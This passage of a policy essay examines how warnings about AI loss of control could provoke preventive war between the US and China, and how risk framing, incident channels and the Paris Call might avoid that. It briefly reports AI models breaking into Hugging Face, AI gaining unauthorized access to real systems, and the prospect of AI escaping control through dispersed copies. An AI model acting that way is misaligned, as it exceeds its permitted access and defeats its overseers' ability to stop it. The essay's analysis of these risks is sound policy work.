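Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about AI and geopolitics, gives some evidence for the opposite view. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that running the games made the organizers much more worried about war. They were particularly concerned that states that had fallen behind might launch "risky and potentially catastrophic attacks" when a rival was about to deploy a transformative system. Players often made strong and successful efforts to keep AI safe, but the game still ended in disaster because a state that was behind started a conflict to avoid living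 under its adversary's values. These are impressions from games in which the players had nothing real to lose, but they suggest that even if a warning about loss of control leads developers to solve the problem, the fear of domination may remain.

In the RAND study, the odds of an attack depend heavily on what leaders believe about AGI. They are highest if leaders expect "explosive growth and decisive military advantages" from it, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops it first. The odds fall if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, because a country that is behind then has time to catch up.

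Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concluded in his newsletter, *Import AI*, that this leaves people who work on AI policy with a dilemma. They can explain to politicians how powerful AI may become, which might make an attack more likely, or they can mostly avoid the subject and hope that AI brings stability once it is that powerful. He expects most people to object immediately that keeping politicians uninformed is crazy, but he doesn't think this settles the matter.

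The trap is real, but Clark's version omits the distinction between believing that AI will be extremely powerful and believing that its owners may be unable to control it. The RAND findings are about leaders who hold the first belief. People who warn about loss of control assert both, and a leader can easily accept one without the other.

### Believing half of the warning

President Trump has accepted the warning that AI will bring decisive power, but not the warning that it is dangerous. He called concerns about AI risk a hoax in September 2026, yet Rendall and colleagues also quote him as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" This is probably the worse half of the warning to accept alone, because it makes a Chinese success look intolerable and gives the United States no reason to hold back.

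The authors of *Demonstrating Restraint* built a simple model that shows how strongly a belief in AI's power can matter. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a weaker state has to decide whether to attack before its rival gains overwhelming power. It would lose *c* in the war, but it would lose a larger amount, *V*, if the rival later used its power to crush it. The rival means well today, and the weaker state sees a chance *p* that this will change, perhaps because a new leader takes office. It holds back only if

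p ≤ c/V

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the war would do a state 10 units of harm and being crushed by its rival would do it 20. The state can then tolerate a 50 percent chance that its rival turns aggressive. If it comes to believe that AI would make its defeat total and permanent, and raises its estimate of the harm from defeat to 100, it can tolerate only a 10 percent chance.

The same model can include fear of an accident. If the weaker state also sees a 10 percent chance that the rival's AI will escape and do equal damage, that risk alone brings it to its limit, so it will hold back only if it trusts the rival completely. The model exaggerates the temptation to attack, because it assumes that the attack works and that the weaker state has no dangerous project of its own. Still, it shows why a warning about another state's AI can be dangerous even between governments on fairly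 good terms.

Leaders who accept the whole warning, and apply it to themselves, should behave differently. In one RAND model of the race, each government decides whether to speed up by comparing the benefits it expects from being first with the risks it perceives. Warnings raise the perceived risks, which weakens the case for speeding up. In Philip Root's model, the United States and China begin with good reasons to sabotage each other, but the outlook improves when he adds dangers that build up over time, such as misalignment. According to RAND, these dangers could create conditions for cooperation.

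Governments can believe that AI is dangerous and still race to build it. In *davekasten's shortform*, a LessWrong thread, one participant guessed that alerting the government to extinction risk would probably slow AI down, but feared that officials might instead conclude, "build it first, don't worry we'll be super careful when we get close." Leopold Aschenbrenner, who took the danger seriously, recommended roughly this in 2024.

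The likely result therefore depends on the beliefs of both governments, and on which projects each of them fears:

| What the two governments believe | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Either country's project could escape control | Mutual restraint, if each can check on the other |
| Only the other country's project could escape | Strong pressure to attack on both sides |
| One government fears both projects, the other fears neither | The worried government slows down, and may consider force when the other doesn't |
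| AI will be decisive, and its owner will control it | A race, with a growing fear of domination |
| AI won't be especially powerful | Little reason to attack, and little protection against an accident |

The American government is now closest to the fourth row. Chinese standards writers have acknowledged that AI could escape control, but it isn't clear whether China's leaders expect it to, or whose laboratories they would blame. Worryingly, an accident at a Chinese company would be enough to move the American government to the second row if the president concluded that American engineers would have prevented it.

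Restraint also requires each government to think that the other is sincere. The Soviet Union cheated on the treaty banning biological weapons even though President Nixon had given them up. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet program who moved to the United States in 1992, said he and his colleagues had assumed that the Americans were still making such weapons too. That belief was convenient for them, and the Soviet military had other reasons to cheat, but Nixon's decision had still failed to convince the officials running the Soviet program that the American one was over.

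### Fear and uncertainty

Governments that don't want a war can still frighten each other into one. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states feel less secure, and their responses may leave everyone in more danger. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who developed the idea in the 1970s, argued that the problem is worse when states can't tell whether a new capability is meant for defense or attack.

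Sarah Kreps applies this argument to AI in her chapter of the 2025 RAND volume on the AGI race. She thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments know little about their rivals' abilities or intentions. The United States and the Soviet Union lived with similar uncertainty from 1945 to 1962, and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI is harder to judge than missiles because the important progress is in code and data. Private companies also do most of the work, so a foreign government may mistake a commercial decision for a national one.

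Kreps concludes that rapid development could be safer than slow development, provided that rivals can observe it. Her argument depends mostly on this condition. She assumes that governments will be able to see test results, the scale of training runs and other signs of progress, but admits that the first country to share such information may put itself at a disadvantage. She says almost nothing about loss of control. The failures she considers are mistakes in AI forecasts that might mislead leaders during a crisis.

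In the same volume, Miles Brundage argues that the speed itself is the danger, because competitors skip safety work to save time. Kreps expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years. Brundage expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, and progress since then has been much closer to his forecast. If the period of ambiguity won't be long, shortening it further would gain little.

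Kreps is more convincing about the dangers of ambiguity than about how to reduce it, and those dangers also apply to warnings. If an expert says that a rival may soon lose control of an AI system but doesn't give the evidence, the warning adds a fear that neither government can verify is justified.

Karl Mueller thinks leaders' beliefs matter more to stability than AI's real abilities. He advises the country leading the race to avoid "overselling the game-changing military and coercive potential of AGI" if its rival is already nervous. He admits that the American government has fairly little influence over how AGI is described, because AI companies have strong reasons to make grand claims to investors.

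Some beliefs about AI give leaders reasons not to attack. Mueller points out that China's leaders might be content to let the Americans build AGI first, then copy their work and put it to better use. In that case, they would want to spy on American laboratories rather than destroy them. They might also doubt that Washington could make much use of an AGI that belonged to a private company. Mueller also observes in RAND's *Heeding the Risks of Geopolitical Instability in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that uncertainty may increase the pressure to act but may also discourage leaders from taking a huge risk to prevent a danger they can't measure.

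He is fairly optimistic that a major war can be deterred, because the harm it would do is obvious. Small, deniable attacks worry him more, because they seem to carry little risk but can escalate. Warnings are therefore more likely to contribute to sabotage than to an air raid, at least at first.

### How a threatened state responds

A government that thinks a rival may attack its AI project will probably take precautions. It can hide the project, strengthen its defenses, spread it over many sites or try to finish sooner. These are sensible ways to survive an attack, but most of them could make it harder to keep control of the AI.

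China has responded to such a threat before. In 1964, as the United States stepped up its war in Vietnam, Mao Zedong began moving important industries deep into the interior, in a program called the Third Front. Planners were to build factories near mountains, scatter them and hide them. The program cost an enormous amount, and many of the factories were so remote that they never worked well. Fear of an attack shaped Chinese industry for more than a decade, although no country attacked the factories.

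Concealment would do the most obvious damage to AI safety. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and the outside evaluator METR both published investigations, and other developers could learn from them. A hidden project would have no outside evaluators and would tell nobody about its accidents. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* similarly argues that secrecy in military projects would prevent the open research and broad collaboration that hard safety problems require.

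In 1975, for example, a nuclear reactor near Leningrad suffered a partial meltdown that exposed weaknesses in its design. Soviet authorities shared little of what they learned with the people running similar reactors, including those at Chernobyl.

Hiding a project also makes it harder to reach an agreement that would remove the threat. In the RAND volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe describe AI as a "dead zone" for arms control, because civilian and military uses look alike and any inspection thorough enough to tell them apart would expose valuable secrets. A government that fears an attack has another reason to keep inspectors out, since an attacker could use their reports to choose targets.

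Mueller notes that hardening data centers, which means making them more resistant to attack, gives a country little extra ability to attack anyone, so it shouldn't alarm a rival very much. But a data center that can survive missiles, hackers and the loss of outside power is also harder for outsiders to shut down. If its own staff lost control of the AI, foreign governments would have fewer ways to help or intervene.

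Dispersal makes this problem worse. Burdette and Demelash recommend "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers" so that an attacker can't stop a project by hitting a few sites. This is good advice for protecting against war, and Frelinger and Mueller also want a more resilient AI industry. But keeping copies of a model in many places gives a project more sites to guard against thieves and gives the model more places to escape from. If something went wrong, the project's owners would have to find and stop every copy, and the redundancy could prevent them from doing so.

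Haste may be the most dangerous response, and ordinary competition already encourages it. Brundage points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if their competitors do. In 2023 companies sometimes held models back for months, but by 2025 outside testers typically had a few days or weeks with a new model. An expected attack would add a deadline, because a government that hopes AI will protect it from bombing has a strong reason to finish developing it before the bombing starts. *Demonstrating Restraint* briefly notes the danger that foreign governments might develop and deploy AI more recklessly to keep up with the United States.

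The Soviet bomb project shows what can happen when a frightened government is in a hurry. Its first plutonium plant, in the Urals, began operating in 1948 and was soon dumping radioactive waste into the Techa River, which villagers used for drinking water. In 1957 a tank of waste exploded there and contaminated a large area. Soviet officials didn't publicly admit the explosion until 1989. The plant helped give the Soviet Union a bomb, so its leaders may have thought the harm was justified. People who lost control of a superintelligence would have no chance to judge afterwards whether the risk had been justified.

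A state that fears another country's AI might also hand dangerous decisions to its own AI. Rendall and colleagues suggest that weaker nuclear powers which are losing ground could be tempted to automate the decision to launch, so that they could still retaliate after a sudden attack. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system of this kind, known as Dead Hand.

A state may also respond outside its own borders. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session of the game Intelligence Rising in which the American team, without attacking anything, blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

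Warnings about a rival's carelessness can therefore help to cause it. American spies who found hidden laboratories, rushed testing and buried data centers would reasonably report that China had become more reckless. Their reports would seem to confirm the original fear, and warnings about Chinese accidents would by then be more accurate.

There is little sign that this has happened yet. Chinese officials complained about the September 2026 warnings, but nobody has shown that they moved or hid any laboratories in response. Commercial secrecy and military competition are already reasons to do so. A state also has much more reason to fear a public threat to sabotage its AI, such as the one Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, than a scientist's warning that everyone's AI is dangerous.

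### The charge that safety is a pretext

Many Chinese officials suspect that American talk about AI safety is a way to hold China back. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, the Chinese government insisted that AI remain under human control, and also opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Shanghai that monopolies and restrictions could turn AI into a game for a few countries and companies. The commerce ministry repeated this complaint in September 2026 when it condemned Dario Amodei's essay.

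The complaint has some basis. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, and about three weeks later Washington imposed sweeping export controls on China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Axios reporters who wrote that Biden's senior officials, in private conversations, worried about ethics, misinformation and jobs but always came back to China. Rendall and colleagues report that in August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, was still stressing the importance of actions that "slow geopolitical rivals." In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo argues that American efforts to slow Chinese companies have also hindered progress toward an international framework for AI safety.

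None of this shows that the warnings are insincere. The chip controls came before most of the warnings, so nobody needed to invent a new danger to justify the controls. Many who warn about AI blame American companies above all, and some want those companies to stop. But officials can easily use a sincere warning for their own purposes, as the Bush administration may have done with the fear of Iraqi weapons.

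The suspicion that AI safety is a trick can do harm even if it is wrong. A Chinese official who holds it will see a request for inspections as spying and a proposed slowdown as a trap, and his refusal will then look reckless in Washington. American researchers can't easily dispel the suspicion by pointing out that they don't work for the government. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites research on Chinese military writing about AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind system that beat leading players of the board game Go. The Chinese researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as part of American state power.

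In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that describing AI development as a race is dangerous whether or not a race exists. They said it implies that getting there first matters most, which discourages the slow and inclusive discussion that a powerful technology needs. If enough people believe the description, it can also start a real race, in which developers neglect safety and the danger of conflict grows. They wanted researchers to describe AI in ways that encourage cooperation instead.

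Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes him as saying that the idea of an American-Chinese race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects remains one. He writes that almost everyone who promotes the stronger versions of this idea is in the West, and that many of them stand to gain from investment or looser rules. The race to AGI that does exist is mostly between American companies.

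This correction is useful, but it may not remain true. China has large AI companies and a government that wants to lead the field, and a fiction that shapes export controls and military budgets has real effects in Beijing. The kind of speech Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh were criticizing also matters. Someone who says that America must beat China is promoting a race, while someone who says that nobody can safely win is arguing against one, unless the audience hears only that the prize is enormous.

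### The case for warning anyway

If AI could escape human control, keeping quiet about the danger would not remove it. A leader who doesn't believe in the danger may be less likely to start a war over it, but he also won't fund safety research, demand outside testing or ask a rival for an agreement.

Leaders would learn of AI's power even if safety researchers stopped talking about it, because companies advertise it, investors fund it, and anyone can see what the latest models do. Leaders would still hear that AI will decide the future of nations, but they would no longer hear that the winner might be unable to control it, a warning that makes winning less attractive. This seems the best answer to Clark's dilemma. The choice he describes, between informing leaders and keeping them ignorant, was available for a few years at most.

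Clark himself seems to favor speaking openly. In the same issue of his newsletter, he reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose authors are much more pessimistic than he is, and praised its clarity under a heading with the words "people should say what they think."

The sizes of the two dangers also matter. Burdette and Demelash consider a preventive war over AI unlikely, while many AI researchers put the chance of extinction at around 10 percent. These estimates can't settle the question alone, because the answer depends on how much a warning changes each risk. The warnings so far have asked mostly for testing, a slower pace and international agreement. Those requests are unlikely to have added much to the danger of war in a year when the American president rejected them.

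When leaders find out may also matter. On October 16, 1962, the day President Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, he and most of his advisers leaned toward bombing them. They kept the discovery secret for six days, and by then he had chosen a naval blockade. An air strike could well have led to nuclear war, since Soviet troops on the island had tactical nuclear weapons that the Americans didn't know about.

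A president who first took loss of control seriously during an AI accident might not have six days. The players in Robot Insurgency, the RAND exercise that Smith and colleagues ran, at least had an hour or two to think about nothing else, and no reason to suspect that China was already preparing its own response. A real president might also not have heard before that an AI system can attack someone without orders, and his advisers would have to convince him of that before they could persuade him not to blame China.

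Some people in Washington are trying to prepare. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on a meeting at which Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu discussed AGI with experts from RAND and elsewhere. They considered possible warning signs and "no-regrets" steps the government could take against misuse, proliferation and loss of control. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) likewise urges national security leaders to prepare for events that could force them to make decisions within the decade, and to include ideas that now seem infeasible or unnecessary in those preparations.

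Early warning doesn't guarantee a measured response. American intelligence officers warned about al-Qaeda for years before the attacks of September 2001, but the government did little to prepare. Eighteen months after the attacks, it invaded Iraq, which had played no part in them.

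## Ways of warning that do not invite force

People who warn about loss of control can choose whom to blame and what to ask for, even though they can't choose how a president will interpret the warning. Climate campaigners faced a similar choice when many of them began calling climate change a security problem, and some scholars worried that the main result would be bigger military budgets. *What's at Stake in Securitising Climate Change* (2013), a working paper from the University of Tübingen, raises the question of how people can talk about climate security "without lending support to military actors." One answer comes from the theory of Olaf Corry, who was also writing about climate change when he distinguished risk framing from threat framing.

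### How a risk differs from a threat

In *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, Corry argues that describing a danger as a risk, which he calls riskification, is different from securitizing it and not just a milder form of it.

Threats and risks have different kinds of causes. With AI, the threat might be one laboratory's system that is about to escape, while the risk lies in the conditions that could lead to an escape, such as companies skipping tests to beat competitors and off switches that nobody has tried.

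A country that treats loss of control as a risk also has to change its own AI industry. A town facing floods has to change in the same way, because part of the danger is in the town itself, in houses on the flood plain and a river wall that needs repair. A nation defending itself against an army can stay as it is, since the danger is outside.

Threats therefore support exceptional measures that should end when the enemy is beaten, while risks support indefinite precautions that make harm less likely or easier to survive. On this view, bombing a rival's laboratory would do little to reduce the risk, because it removes one possible source of an accident while other laboratories continue to hurry and use untested methods.

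Corry used the theory to question a common claim that governments had securitized climate change. Politicians had used alarming language, but they mostly followed it with emissions targets, carbon prices and flood defenses. Encouragingly, no government has bombed another country's coal plants to limit climate change. However, global emissions are still close to their highest level ever.

### One warning in three versions

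Suppose an official believes that an AI system could escape human control and kill everyone. She could present this as a threat to the nation:

> China's laboratories are building an AI they can't control. If it escapes, it could kill every American. We have to stop them before they finish.

She could present it as a threat to humanity:

> Someone will soon build an AI that nobody can control. If it escapes, it could kill everyone. Governments must do whatever it takes to prevent this.

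Or she could present it as a governable risk:

> Developers here and abroad are training AI systems without knowing whether they can control them. If one escapes, it could kill everyone. No developer should train a more powerful system until outsiders have tested its safeguards, and governments should tell each other at once when something goes wrong.

| | Threat to the nation | Threat to humanity | Governable risk |
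|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the danger | China's laboratories | The AI, or whoever is about to build it | Haste and untested methods in every country |
| What needs protecting | The United States | Everyone | Everyone, by changing how developers work |
| Measures it supports | Sabotage, air strikes, a faster American project | A worldwide ban, emergency powers, force against holdouts | Outside tests, licenses, working off switches, incident reports, a halt until safeguards work |
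| How force could follow | Directly | If one country becomes the obstacle | If officials decide that only the rival ignores the precautions |

The governable-risk version is just as explicit about how many people could die, but it leaves out the foreign culprit and the demand for unlimited means. An official who fully believed it would therefore have nobody in particular to attack.

Real warnings have taken this form. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups wrote to the leaders of the US Senate that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity." They blamed American companies and asked for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits. One signer, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, is a sister organization of the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, co-wrote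 the proposal for mutual sabotage. People from the same circle have evidently framed the danger in very different ways.

Five days later, 22 leaders, from countries including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They mentioned AI systems that had recently gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems," but named no company or country. They called for mandatory testing before release, shared reporting of serious incidents, and work toward an international institution that could convene governments when AI crossed certain thresholds of ability. They did not mention extinction, which probably made it easier to collect signatures.

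Even a careful speaker can't control how others use a warning. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that an institution's mandate is closely related to the framing its staff use, so a defense ministry could turn "laboratories without outside tests are dangerous" into an accusation against China's laboratories.

### Objections to the risk framing

Many people who fear extinction find this kind of language too calm. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed world leaders' calls for pacing and coordination at the United Nations, but said that "the urgency of our shared situation requires practical solutions."

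The objection is about substance as well as tone. Managing a risk usually means accepting some of it, and a small chance of extinction adds up. If precautions left a 1 percent chance each year, the chance over fifty years would be about 40 percent. Precautions may also fail. If Eliezer Yudkowsky is right that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, any honest test would show that developers should stop.

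Risk policy can go as far as banning an activity. Governments phased out the gases that damage the ozone layer as a precaution, without treating the countries that made them as enemies. But a worldwide ban on AI development raises the question of what to do if a country refuses to comply, and MIRI's draft treaty includes disrupting that country's project. For anyone who thinks only a halt is safe enough, framing AI as a risk may just postpone the argument about force.

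Another objection is that precaution can spread security measures into ordinary life. In *Governing Terrorism Through Risk* (2007), Claudia Aradau and Rens van Munster examined the "war on terror" as a form of risk management and argued that when officials face a catastrophic danger nobody can calculate, they tend to plan for the worst case and act without waiting for proof. This reasoning supported the surveillance and detention of people who had done nothing wrong. Corry reports the broader complaint that thinking in terms of risk makes exceptional measures permanent and extends them to hypothetical dangers.

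Precautions against AI could follow the same pattern. A government might track every advanced chip, vet researchers, and monitor what people run on rented computers. Hobson and Corry's worry about emergency powers also applies, since officials would have no obvious place to stop.

Aradau and van Munster's argument also shows that precaution doesn't guarantee peace. Dick Cheney's one-percent doctrine was precautionary, and the same kind of reasoning helped justify the invasion of Iraq. Corry's theory suggests that this happened because officials were taking precautions against an enemy instead of changing the conditions that made an attack possible. A risk framing that keeps a named enemy may be no safer than a threat framing, and could be worse because it requires less evidence.

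Finally, people may abandon the risk framing after a serious incident. If an escaped system killed thousands of people, the public would want to know who was responsible long before investigators had explained which safeguards had failed.

The Chernobyl accident in 1986 is a more hopeful example. Soviet officials said nothing publicly for two days, which infuriated neighboring countries. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires states to notify each other of nuclear accidents whose effects might cross borders. It helped that nobody had reason to think the explosion was an attack, and that Soviet citizens were its main victims. An AI accident could look like a cyberattack for days, so whether other governments treated it as an accident might depend on how quickly investigators could show that no government had ordered it.

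### Returning to ordinary politics

One possible remedy for a warning that has gone wrong is desecuritization, a return to normal politics. *A Well-Intentioned Curse*, an essay on climate policy, recommends it, arguing that states took over climate change once it became a security issue and pursued their national interests, so it should return to an open debate in which different views compete. But the essay also calls the concept greatly underspecified.

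The political scientist Lene Hansen distinguishes four ways an issue can stop being treated as a security threat. Rivals can settle into a stable relationship and gradually stop describing each other as mortal threats, as the superpowers did for a while in the 1970s. Another danger can take the issue's place on the security agenda. Politicians can offer a settlement that removes the reason for alarm. Or people can stop talking about the issue.

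Staying silent is the easiest way to avoid inviting force, but it does nothing about the danger. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an analysis from the British defense institute RUSI, describes how the risks were kept off the agenda in February 2025. The summit opened with the message that delegates could dismiss existential risk as science fiction, and people who wanted to present companies' safety frameworks had to do so in hotels around the city. Less than eighteen months later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

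Desecuritization also applies only to issues that have already been securitized, and governments have mostly not securitized loss of control. The American government has, however, long treated China's progress in AI as a security threat. It would make more sense to desecuritize that rivalry and keep talking about the danger of losing control. AI researchers can't desecuritize the rivalry by choosing better words, because Washington and Beijing have many other reasons to distrust each other, including Taiwan.

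### Including one's own side

A warning is harder to use against a rival if the speaker applies it to projects at home. The groups that wrote to the Senate asked for measures that Congress could pass without China's agreement. Because those measures would have burdened American companies, Chinese officials had less reason to dismiss the danger as a pretext.

The drawback is that a rival can quote these admissions to justify sabotage. A Chinese official could quote an American laboratory's own employees, for example. But he could make nearly as strong a case from the published accounts of the summer's break-ins, so the employees would gain little by keeping quiet. His case would also be weaker if the American government were visibly making its laboratories safer.

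People who sign a joint warning can't easily accuse each other without accusing themselves. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in 2025, has the support of more than 300 prominent people, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. According to its *Individual Signatories* page, they include Jie Tang, who founded the Chinese developer Z.ai, and Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI. The signatories want international limits that would apply to everyone. Hendrycks and Khoja also use the term "red lines", but for the point at which one state would start disrupting another's project.

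### What the Paris Call commits its signers to

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on November 9, 2026, goes into more detail. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including Britain, France, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Hugging Face also signed, a few months after OpenAI's models attacked it. In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) counted six countries and ten companies the day after the meeting.

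The Paris Call is a clear case of risk framing, because it doesn't claim that anyone's survival is at stake. It refers to "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control," blames nobody in particular for them, and says that no state or company can manage them alone.

They promise to develop a common framework for testing the most advanced models and to publish results that aren't sensitive. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to set up ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

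Other passages are much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk," which leaves much room for argument. On accidents, the signers only recognize the value of sharing timely information about serious "AI control incidents" and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the Call lacks teeth.

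The promise about shutdown is the most relevant to war. A government that knows a foreign company can stop its own model has less reason to stop the model by force. But the government would have to be able to verify that the company can do this. The United States and China, the two governments whose conflict matters most, didn't sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion. Google and Meta didn't sign either.

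### What the United States and China have agreed

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that economic officials had discussed early warnings of possible threats before the summit.

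ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' wording, which is nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The White House calls it "Super Intelligence," President Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese call it AI. Neither passage defines an incident, mentions loss of control or sets a deadline for reporting. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Chinese account of the talks did include a demand that AI stay "always under human control," but Xi's offer of joint action was about misuse.

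CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a good precedent. Each country promised to tell the other immediately about any accidental or unauthorized incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. A similar promise about escaped AI systems could stop a president from mistaking an accident for an attack.

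Such a channel is useful only if someone answers. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister refused a call from his American counterpart. An AI company might also hide from its own government that an AI had escaped, and the government would then have nothing to report.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." This is broader than the understanding Xi reached with President Biden in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the new agreement will work. The agreement deals with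 armies that deliberately hand decisions to AI, so it would do nothing about a system that escapes from a company. It might help after an escape, because a person would have to decide on any major military response.

Trump also told NBC that he and Xi favored "minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what those were, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). This is a real change for a president who had called the danger a hoax two months earlier, but it is still far from accepting limits. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) sums up the remaining disagreement in its headline.

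Bessent used both framings in a single interview. AsiaOne reports that he praised the agreement and also said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Washington had tightened its chip restrictions three days before the summit. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says the two countries will draw up an action plan for "strategic stability," which sounds more like the détente in Hansen's account than friendship. Détente may be enough, since rivals can want a warning about an accident without trusting each other.

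### Riding out the danger

A government can also lower the stakes without persuading anyone that AI threatens human survival. Frelinger and Mueller propose this for the United States in their "AGI Rideout" strategy. In nuclear planning, a force that can ride out an attack can still strike back afterward, so its leaders don't have to fire at the first alarm. Drawing on developments that stabilized the Cold War, Frelinger and Mueller want an AI industry that is hard to cripple and ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, so that the United States can avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes.

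The resilience part of the plan fits Corry's idea of risk policy, because the United States would reduce its own vulnerability and leave the rival's project alone. It could also do this without China's agreement.

Better defenses would probably weaken the motive to attack if that motive is fear of domination. China would gain less by sabotaging an industry that could soon recover, and the United States would have less to fear from a Chinese lead. In the invented example based on *Demonstrating Restraint*, a war does 10 units of harm and total defeat does 100, so a state could tolerate at most a 10 percent chance that its rival turns aggressive. If better defenses cut the harm from defeat to 40 units, the state could tolerate a 25 percent chance.

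But the countermeasures could backfire. If the United States could neutralize Chinese weapons, Chinese planners might conclude that it was preparing to strike first. The superpowers had similar fears about each other's missile defenses before the 1972 treaty.

Rideout does much less to reduce the fear of an accident. In the same example, a 10 percent chance of a disastrous escape was enough on its own to bring the state to its limit, and stronger defenses against domination wouldn't change that. Like Mazarr's plan, Rideout offers no protection against an accident that kills everyone. Frelinger and Mueller don't try to slow AI development, so a president who adopted their strategy would need another way to make an accident in a Chinese laboratory less likely.
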